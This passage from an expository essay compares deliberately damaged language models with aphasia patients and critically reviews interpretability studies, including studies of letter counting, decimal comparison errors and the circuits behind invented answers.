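Here *f*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the rates of symptom *k* after feed-forward and attention damage to the same layer of the same model, at the same severity. The average differences gave a distance of 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when the researchers zeroed whole matrices. Both results are unlikely to be chance, because separating feed-forward from attention gave the largest distance of the 35 ways to divide seven matrices into groups of three and four.

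Inference from errors has to work in the other direction, from the symptoms to the damaged part. When a statistical classifier was given the symptoms from one kind of damage to a model it had not been trained on, it could tell feed-forward from attention damage only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference is clear when averaged over many cases but barely detectable in a single case. Caramazza expected the opposite from patients, although he would have studied the mistakes themselves and not just counted types of symptom.

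It is also unclear which symptoms make up the difference. In a sample of outputs, the judgements of a second AI scorer, Gemma 4, matched Gemini's 93.6% of the time. Gemma's scores also differed between key and feed-forward damage, but not in the same symptoms. Roll and colleagues conclude that feed-forward damage makes outputs vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage does more harm to fluency and word forms. But in their matched comparison, false starts, which they class as a fluency problem, were more common after feed-forward damage.

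The symptoms occurred in very similar proportions across the three families. The average similarity between families was about 0.94, where 1 means identical proportions. Models trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, but in similar proportions.

Some of this similarity existed before the damage. When asked for connected text, undamaged models already repeated themselves, used stock phrases or wandered off the topic at an average rate of 32.3% per symptom, compared with 33.4% after damage. The researchers had set every model to choose the most probable next piece of text, which encourages repetition. This makes the high similarity between families less impressive, but it doesn't undermine the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage, because both started from the same undamaged model.

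### Comparing damaged models with patients

Roll and colleagues used the same scoring on 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs. Word-finding difficulty appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the outputs. Repetition was more common in the models, appearing in 43.4% of the outputs and 10.9% of the human samples.

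People's symptoms also tended to occur together. In a smaller set that experts scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised and don't follow from the structure of language.

The type of injury may explain part of this difference. Zeroing one matrix in one layer is much more selective than a stroke, which often damages several neighbouring components at once. Models might show more symptoms together if researchers damaged several parts at a time.

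Earlier studies had reported that damaged language models resemble people with particular types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found such resemblances, but only one remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Models with damaged key matrices resembled people with anomic aphasia, who mainly have trouble finding words, with a similarity of 0.81. People without aphasia scored 0.70 on the same comparison, so the resemblance is not specific to a disorder.

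### The same pictures, but not the same mistakes

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, asked more narrowly whether damaged models and patients have trouble naming the same pictures. Their study draws on the two-stage account of naming, in which a speaker first selects a word that fits the meaning and then assembles its sounds. Saying "dog" for a cat suggests a problem with selecting the word, and saying "mat" suggests a problem with assembling its sounds.

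Researchers compared how 88 people with aphasia after a stroke and LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that processes both images and text, named the same 175 pictures. They damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by adding random noise to its weights. They varied the amount of noise and the share of units affected, and repeated everything with 50 sets of random numbers, which produced about 37 million naming attempts.

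LLaVA builds words from fragments of spelling and has no stage for assembling sounds, so Yang and colleagues expected its mistakes of meaning to occur on the same pictures as the patients', but not its mistakes of sound. For each kind of response, the table shows the correlation between how often each picture produced it in the model and in the patients. The examples, for a picture of a cat, are invented.

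| Response | Example | Should it match patients? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | yes | 0.50 |
| Word related in meaning | "dog" | yes | 0.32 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | "rat" | yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | "chair" | yes | 0.44 |
| No response | none | unclear | 0.42 |
| Invented word that sounds similar | "cag" | unclear | 0.35 |
| Real word that sounds similar | "mat" | no | 0.11 |
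| Invented word that sounds different | "spoff" | no | 0.08 |

Six categories matched and two did not, which Yang and colleagues present as confirming their predictions. But they had called two of the six predicted matches ambiguous, as the table shows, and a few paragraphs later wrote that "six categories should align and two should not". Only six of the eight predictions were firm. The group's earlier work had also found that the model rarely made errors such as "mat" as often as patients do, so the researchers already had a reason to expect a mismatch in that category.

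The result for invented words such as "cag" fits poorly with the two-stage account, which holds that these errors arise when the speaker assembles the sounds. A model with no such stage made them on many of the same pictures as patients did. Yang and colleagues suggest that how difficult a word is to select determines where these errors occur. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they could have counted a correlation close to zero as support too.

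A simpler explanation for most of the table is that some pictures are hard for both the patients and the model. Hard pictures produce more failures of nearly every kind, so most kinds will be correlated. The patients and the model were much less similar in how they failed. Whenever the patients' most common mistake on a picture was anything other than silence, the model's was different. For 45 pictures, the patients' most common mistake was an invented word or a real word that sounded like the right one, while LLaVA's was always to give no answer.

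The mismatch for words like "mat" also depends on averaging over layers. When the researchers damaged only layer 19, the correlation was 0.27, not far below the 0.32 for errors of meaning. With 175 pictures, a correlation of 0.27 is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the fact that layer 19 was the best of 40. Yang and colleagues also show that words made of similar fragments don't tend to sound alike. This finding is about the fragments, and the model might still have learned something about sounds from its training text.

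### Stroke lesions as an outside standard

Several of the researchers who worked with Yang on using a model to support a theory about people have also proposed using evidence from people to check theories about models. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability lacks an independent test of which parts of a model matter for language. Models can keep their scores on some popular benchmarks after losing 40% of their layers, so those scores are a poor guide. They say a century of research on strokes could provide a better guide.

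The researchers trained a statistical program on patient data to predict which brain regions were damaged, based on the proportions of different errors each patient made. They then used it to predict a brain injury from the errors of a damaged LLaVA. To test the prediction, they averaged the injuries of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The predicted injury matched this average better than chance in 67% of the conditions for naming pictures and 68.3% of those for completing sentences. The patient database covers 410 people, but these analyses used only 214 and 184 of them, respectively.

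This comparison would probably succeed whatever had produced the errors. If someone typed in an invented list of error proportions, the program would predict the kind of injury that patients with those errors tend to have, and five such patients would tend to have that injury. The test therefore shows that patients' errors carry information about their injuries. That is useful to know, but it reveals little about LLaVA, because the comparison doesn't take into account which layer the researchers damaged. A standard for interpretability would have to connect the errors to the model's own parts.

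### When later layers make up for the damage

Roll and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. Damaging a single layer produced no symptoms they could detect. When they zeroed 25% of the gate weights in several layers at once, the model got stuck repeating itself in 41% of outputs. The same damage to key matrices left the rate at about 2%.

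An important part of a model can seem unimportant when a researcher removes it. One reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. This can happen without any new learning, because later components respond to the running total from earlier layers and may behave differently as soon as a contribution is missing. For example, a later component may add support for an answer only when that answer is still weak.

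Suppose component A adds 6 points of support for the right answer. Component B, in a later layer, adds 4 points if the answer has no support by then, and nothing otherwise.

| Removed | Support for the right answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 6 |
| A and B | 0 |

Removing A causes a loss of only 2 points, although A normally provides all the support. Removing B causes no loss, so a researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that B has no role. This is another way Farah's locality assumption can fail, because damage to A changes what the intact B does.

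Researchers can find self-repair in a model by removing component A together with component B, which they suspect compensates for its loss, or by removing A while holding B at its normal activity. Nobody can do this with a patient. However, both tests require the researcher to suspect B first, and a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to consider.

Self-repair could explain the result at seven billion parameters, but Roll and colleagues don't claim that it does. Larger models may simply have more spare capacity, or the prompts may have been too easy to reveal mild damage. In the smaller models, damage in roughly the last third of the layers had almost no effect. These layers have the fewest others after them to compensate, so self-repair is unlikely to be the main reason.

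### States the model never met in training

Another objection is that an ablation may do harm that has nothing to do with the component's normal work. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain that a component's activity is rarely zero. Setting it to zero may give later components an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike any they received in training, and their response to it may be meaningless. If the model then fails, researchers can't tell whether it needed the component's information or was disrupted by the unusual input.

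Hanna and colleagues question a 2024 study that looked for a language network in models much as neuroscientists look for one in the brain. The researchers picked the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of invented words. When they set those units to zero, the models performed worse. But a few units in these models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding those values can ruin a model's performance. Comparing activity levels is likely to pick out these units, so the study may have found fragile units rather than a language network.

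Roll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results. This is a weak check because the average was almost zero, only 0.2% of the size of the weights it replaced. When the researchers used the average of each row or column, which was a little further from zero, the contrast between key and feed-forward damage looked much less like the original.

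Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen weights is a more convincing control. In one Gemma model, this had almost no effect on the length of answers, while zeroing the key matrices in 13 layers shortened them to about a tenth of their usual length. So the location of the damage mattered, although damage there might still have been so harmful because it put the model in an unfamiliar state.

Damage to a brain also produces states it has never been in. But most patients in these studies had months to adapt before testing, whereas researchers tested the models immediately after damaging them. They could instead retrain a damaged model first, as Welbourne and Lambon Ralph did with a network for reading.

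### Keeping one circuit and disrupting the rest

Hanna and colleagues use activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another ordinary input instead of setting it to zero. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Suppose researchers run the model on the plural phrase but replace some of its activity with activity from the singular one. If the model still prefers "are", the replaced activity was not needed to tell plural from singular.

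They used this to look for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that can perform a task when everything else carries activity from the wrong input. They measured how well a circuit does this as its faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_full − *m*_corrupted)

Here *m* is a score for the task, such as the probability of the right verbs minus the probability of the wrong ones. If the full model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model scores −0.6 and the circuit scores 0.6, then *F* = 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit whose *F* reached 0.85.

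Fedorenko and others argue that the brain's language regions handle both grammar and word meanings but not reasoning. This led researchers to ask whether language models have a similar division. If they do, circuits for "formal" tasks such as verb agreement should share many connections with each other and few with circuits for "functional" tasks such as recalling that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers compared circuits for such tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters.

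The circuits overlapped little in both cases. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. Two circuits of 100 connections each would score about 0.15 if they shared 26. By this measure, the models have no single network for the form of language.

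They also ran each circuit on the other tasks, and the results supported a division between formal and functional tasks. Circuits for one formal task had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks. The median was only 0.01 for formal circuits on functional tasks and 0.05 for functional circuits on formal tasks. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated the formal tasks from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

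Hanna and colleagues prefer this second measure with good reason, since counting overlap gives a trivial connection the same weight as a vital one. But a median of 0.11 means that most of the ability to do one formal task did not transfer to another, so the evidence for a shared formal mechanism is suggestive at best.

Testing whether a circuit is enough for a task improves on testing only whether the model needs it, because self-repair may let a model manage without a circuit that is enough on its own. The study also shows that researchers can look for separate mechanisms without using mistakes as evidence. It used tasks the models do well and compared what the circuits could still do.

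### What full access changes

Access to every weight removes several problems that held back research on patients. In the dispute over reading, the triangle modellers could only guess how much MA had relied on meaning before her illness. Researchers can test a language model before they damage it. Without that comparison, Roll and colleagues might have blamed the damage for repetition that was already there. Researchers also don't have to wait for a rare injury, such as damage to M alone in the example of regions A, B and M.

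They also know which part they damaged, so they can check whether it can be inferred from the errors. So far the results are mixed. Roll and colleagues' classifier was barely better than guessing, while Yang and colleagues report that their group has recovered the damage settings from LLaVA's naming errors. Both groups had already damaged models in thousands of ways and recorded the results. Cognitive neuropsychologists have never had such a catalogue for the human mind, so they had to rely on a theory of what each injury would do.

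Even with full access to a model, researchers have to decide which parts to damage and how to describe what those parts do. The seven matrices are convenient because engineers gave them names, but one matrix may contribute to many abilities, just as one transistor contributes to many games. Plaut and Shallice knew which connections they had cut in their reading network, but still had to examine the undamaged network to test their explanation of its errors. Similarly, zeroing a gate matrix can produce "kneec", but researchers have to examine the model while it answers correctly to find out what that matrix normally contributes to an answer like "knife".

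## Choosing model failures as targets for interpretability

A stock failure is a mistake that an undamaged language model makes reliably, such as miscounting the letters in a word, ranking 9.11 above 9.8, or inventing an answer to a question that has none. Researchers have looked for the causes of all three inside models whose weights are public.

When an unmodified model makes a mistake, the same training that gave it its abilities also produced the mistake. The mistake is therefore more like an optical illusion than a stroke patient's symptom, which results from damage. Researchers studying it don't have to assume that damage only removes components, but they still have to work out which of several possible causes produced the mistake.

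### Counting letters

Many models used to miscount the Rs in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives a common explanation, which is that models have no concept of a letter. Software cuts text into tokens, which are often parts of words, before a model receives it.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) explains why tokens need not prevent a model from counting letters. The number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", a model that has learned that the first contains one R and the second contains two only has to add those counts.

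Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested whether models have learned letter counts. They prompted Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of two to nine billion parameters with text such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the count from a model's internal activity. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words outside the training set. They could do this whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The probes' accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues concluded that models often compute the right count but that their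 last layers then suppress it.

The probes are good evidence that models have information about letters, but weaker evidence that the models had computed the answer, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each letter. The probe for P is trained to count only P, whereas the model has to get the letter from the prompt. The model might have information about every letter in "apple" without selecting the count for P.

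The evidence for suppression also has a weakness. Datta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong and measured, layer by layer, the gap in probability between its answer and the right one. This gap can grow even as the right answer becomes more likely. For example, if the right answer rises from 5% to 20% in the last layers while the wrong one rises from 6% to 50%, the gap grows from 1 point to 30. A second test gave some support for suppression. In one Qwen model, the researchers copied the activity of a single attention head from a prompt the model handled correctly into an altered prompt, which made the model less inclined to give the original answer.

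The mistakes alone were informative. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", which suggests a default answer rather than a failed attempt to count, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. But a model with no information about letters might use the same default, so the answers couldn't show that the models had this information, as the probes did.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 leading models could answer the strawberry question, but ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still failed on slight variations of it. Gemini failed when the question had an extra R and a parenthesis. These few examples were chosen from attempts to make the models fail, and developers have since released newer models, so the examples don't show how common the failure is now.

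### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

Tokens are also a popular explanation for mistakes with decimals. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tokenizers often split "9.11" into "9", "." and "11", while "9.9" becomes "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will pick 9.11 as the larger number, because 11 is larger than 9.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reported that the error also depends on the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but always compared them correctly in a simpler one. The numbers were the same in both formats, so the way they were split into tokens can't fully explain the error.

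Sandoval's other pairs of numbers count further against it. In each of the pairs below, comparing the last tokens gives the wrong answer.

| Pair | Last tokens | Answer in question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 8 and 11 | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 7 and 12 | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 85 and 9 | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 4 and 25 | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 9 and 11 | wrong |

The model got three of the five right, so it can't simply have been comparing the last tokens. Psychologists drew the same kind of inference from patients, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. Both pairs it got wrong include a number ending in ".11", which might reflect something in the training data, but two pairs are too few to tell.

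To find the cause inside the model, Sandoval copied the output of the attention mechanism in layer 10 from the prompt that worked into the one that failed. The model then answered correctly. Copying in the other direction produced the mistake. If this is right, attention in layer 10 carries the effect of the prompt's format.

There are reasons to be cautious about Sandoval's result. One passage says that the repair needs all 32 attention heads in the layer, while others say that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough. The main text says that one prompt format always fails, but the appendix uses a prompt in that format as its example of the format that works. Sandoval ran the main tests 1,000 times, but with the model set to choose the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should produce the same answer each time. The repair also failed on 10.9 and 10.11, so at best Sandoval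 found a way to correct one model's answer to one question.

Sandoval also lists error rates for other models, but some, such as 5% and 95%, are impossible with the ten runs per model that the paper describes. All the models are older, so the study doesn't show whether the leading models of 2026 still make this mistake.

### Inventing an answer

When a model makes up an answer, it may have failed to detect that it lacked the information, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no known answer and questions about passages that didn't contain the answer. They did not study wrong answers to questions that a model could have answered.

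Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin:

Δ = *s*_answer − *s*_abstain

Here *s*_answer is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and *s*_abstain is the highest score of any token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

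Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions. When an answerable question was paired at random with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. Models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that models carry signs that a question is unanswerable and often fail to act on them. This may be true, but the 81% is an average over all the questions, and the signs might have been missing for the questions on which the models invented answers.

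To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and feed-forward network a dial that could turn it down. They trained the dials to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, then added pressure to turn every dial up or every dial down. A median of 5.2% of a model's parts had dials that resisted this pressure. The researchers divided these into parts that promote answering, which tended to be in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining, which came later and were often too weak to change the outcome.

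Amplifying the parts had effects that fitted these labels. When the researchers moderately strengthened the parts for abstaining, the rate of invented answers fell from 30% to 20%, though models also declined 42% of answerable questions instead of 32%. Removing the parts that supposedly promote answering, however, made models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changing the other way. The researchers suggest that these parts help models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If so, "promotes answering" is at best an incomplete description of them.

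Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activity of these parts to decide when a model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own decisions. Most of the improvement came from declining only 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, which fits the other figures, the rate of invented answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%.

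Sometimes a model's answer shows that it noticed a problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on coding tasks that were impossible or involved things that don't exist. The models that invented least seemed the most likely to say that something was wrong before going ahead anyway, but the correlation was modest and could have been due to chance. Without such a warning, we can't tell from the answer whether the model noticed the problem. Confident invention was the most common behaviour in every model tested, so this failure has persisted longer than miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

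### Reasons to start from a failure

Mistakes can distinguish between theories that predict the same right answers. A model will correctly compare 9.8 with 9.5 whether it compares the numbers' values or only their last tokens, just as either reading route can pronounce MAID. The two theories predict different answers for 9.8 and 9.11, but they also do so for 8.7 and 8.12, which Sandoval's model got right. Researchers need questions like these, and famous failures are only one source of them.

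Failures also have practical advantages. Researchers can usually tell easily whether a model has made the mistake, and a small change to the prompt may prevent it. They can then use activation patching between a prompt that works and a nearly identical one that fails. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing a proposed mechanism under conditions that produce or prevent a behaviour, including conditions in which the model fails.

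Some failures, especially invented answers, matter to the people who use the models. Finding a failure's cause might lead to a repair, but it doesn't guarantee one. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four interpretability methods for correcting errors in a safety-critical task. It concluded that they could not correct the errors, even though the model represented the necessary information almost perfectly.

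### Reasons to be wary of one

The same failure can have more than one cause. Vilas and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to recall a fact, either because the fact was never in its training data or because the prompt didn't elicit it. The mechanisms are presumably different, and a good theory should distinguish them.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar case. In the models that miscounted repeated words, a single feed-forward network responded to the format of the prompt and replaced a correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Larger models could count but had a different problem, in which attention failed to pass on signs that something in the prompt was unusual. The study tried five variations in wording but examined the models' internal workings on only one prompt per condition, so these explanations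 may not hold more widely. Still, "models can't count" could turn out to cover several impairments with separate causes, as the label "Broca's aphasia" does.

A failure may also disappear without a change in the underlying mechanism. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. A model can learn that answer and still miscount the letters in an invented word. Researchers can keep studying an old model if its weights are public, but they may be explaining a mistake that no current model makes.

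The history of patients also suggests a problem with how researchers choose their targets. GR and KF were important because leading theories implied that such patients could not exist. The strawberry question became famous because people were surprised that a capable model could get it wrong, but their surprise did not come from a theory of how models work. A more obscure mistake would be a better target if it contradicted such a theory.

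### Starting from what models do well

Vilas and colleagues prefer to begin with an ability, which they define as a task with inputs and outputs, such as returning "Paris" when given "France" and "capital". They then propose the steps a model might use and look for the parts of it that carry them out.

In one of their candidate mechanisms for recalling facts, the model finds the capital of France roughly by adding support for everything it associates with France and everything it associates with capitals, then choosing the answer with the most support. With invented numbers, "France" might give 3 points each to Paris and Lyon, and "capital" 2 points each to Paris and Rome, so Paris wins with 5 points.

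This theory also predicts mistakes, so a researcher who starts from a success can still use errors to test the explanation. Without the support from "capital", the model may output "Lyon", and without the support from "France", it may output "Rome". Vilas and colleagues don't develop the example this way, but the reasoning is the same as for a patient who misreads YACHT by rule.

Hanna and colleagues also studied tasks that models do well. Vilas and colleagues describe a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah to study networks "without a priori theories", starting with their smallest elements, rather than with abilities or failures, and working upwards. They object that researchers always make assumptions when they decide what to measure, and that findings from small networks may not apply to large ones. They compare Olah's approach to projects that set out to map all the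 brain's connections, which one critic said had "overpromised and underdelivered".

### Which of the old limits still apply

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also draws lessons from neuroscience. Like the paper by Vilas and colleagues, it relies mainly on studies of neurons, circuits and brain activity. Neither paper compares a model's well-known failures with patients' errors. That comparison and the first two rows of this table are inferences from the history of cognitive neuropsychology.

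| Limit on research with patients | Research on models |
|---|---|
| Injuries were accidental and nobody could repeat them. | This no longer applies. |
| Researchers rarely knew what a patient could do before the injury. | Researchers can test a model before they change it. |
| Researchers assumed that everyone shared one architecture. | Researchers can test this by comparing models. |
| Several theories could explain the same errors. | This still applies. |
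| Locating a part did not explain what it did. | This still applies. |

Both papers discuss the last three limits as problems for interpretability. Vilas and colleagues note that researchers often don't say which models a claim is meant to cover. The case studies suggest that they should, because the findings differed between models. The parts that Nguyen and colleagues identified made up 11.8% of one Gemma model and 2.0% of a larger one. Datta and colleagues traced the miscounting to the last two layers in a Qwen model, but almost entirely to a single feed-forward network in a Llama model.

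Models might still share something more abstract, such as the steps of a computation. Hu and colleagues cite research in which these steps stayed much the same across training and model sizes, while the components carrying them out changed. If that is common, studying one model could help researchers work out the steps that others follow, but help little in locating the components responsible. Caramazza's argument from a single patient assumed that people share an architecture of processing components. Researchers would have to establish something similar for models before drawing general conclusions from one of them.

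Even when researchers have access to every weight, more than one theory may fit the results. Vilas and colleagues point out that different algorithms can produce the same ability, and Hu and colleagues add that researchers can divide a model's activity into features in more than one way. The dispute over reading had the same problem, because both theories could be made to fit almost any patient.

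Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which a theory would probably fail if it were wrong. They suggest asking whether a method would reveal that a mechanism was absent. The probability gap that Datta and colleagues used does badly by this standard, because it can grow just because a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Researchers could check such a measure on a network built without suppression.

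Hu and colleagues divide the step from locating a part to explaining it into several smaller ones. One is to show that a model uses the information a probe can decode. Researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. For letter counting, a researcher could change the model's internal count from two to three and see whether the answer changes. If the output is still "1", the count was decodable but had no influence on the answer.

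Another step is to find out what a part does, which removing it may not reveal. When researchers temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Part of the immediate effect came from disturbing other regions, so it exaggerated the silenced region's role. Nguyen and colleagues removed parts that were supposed to promote answering, but the models then answered more often, which raises a similar question about what those parts do.

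The last step is to work out how the parts depend on each other. Mice waiting to make a movement show preparatory activity on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could apparently restore the other's activity, which silencing only one side would not have established.

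Sandoval's study falls well short of this. Copying attention from one prompt to another shows that layer 10 affects the answer, but not what the layer does with the numbers. An explanation would have to include how a prompt's format changes the comparison, and why the model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly but not 10.9 and 10.11.
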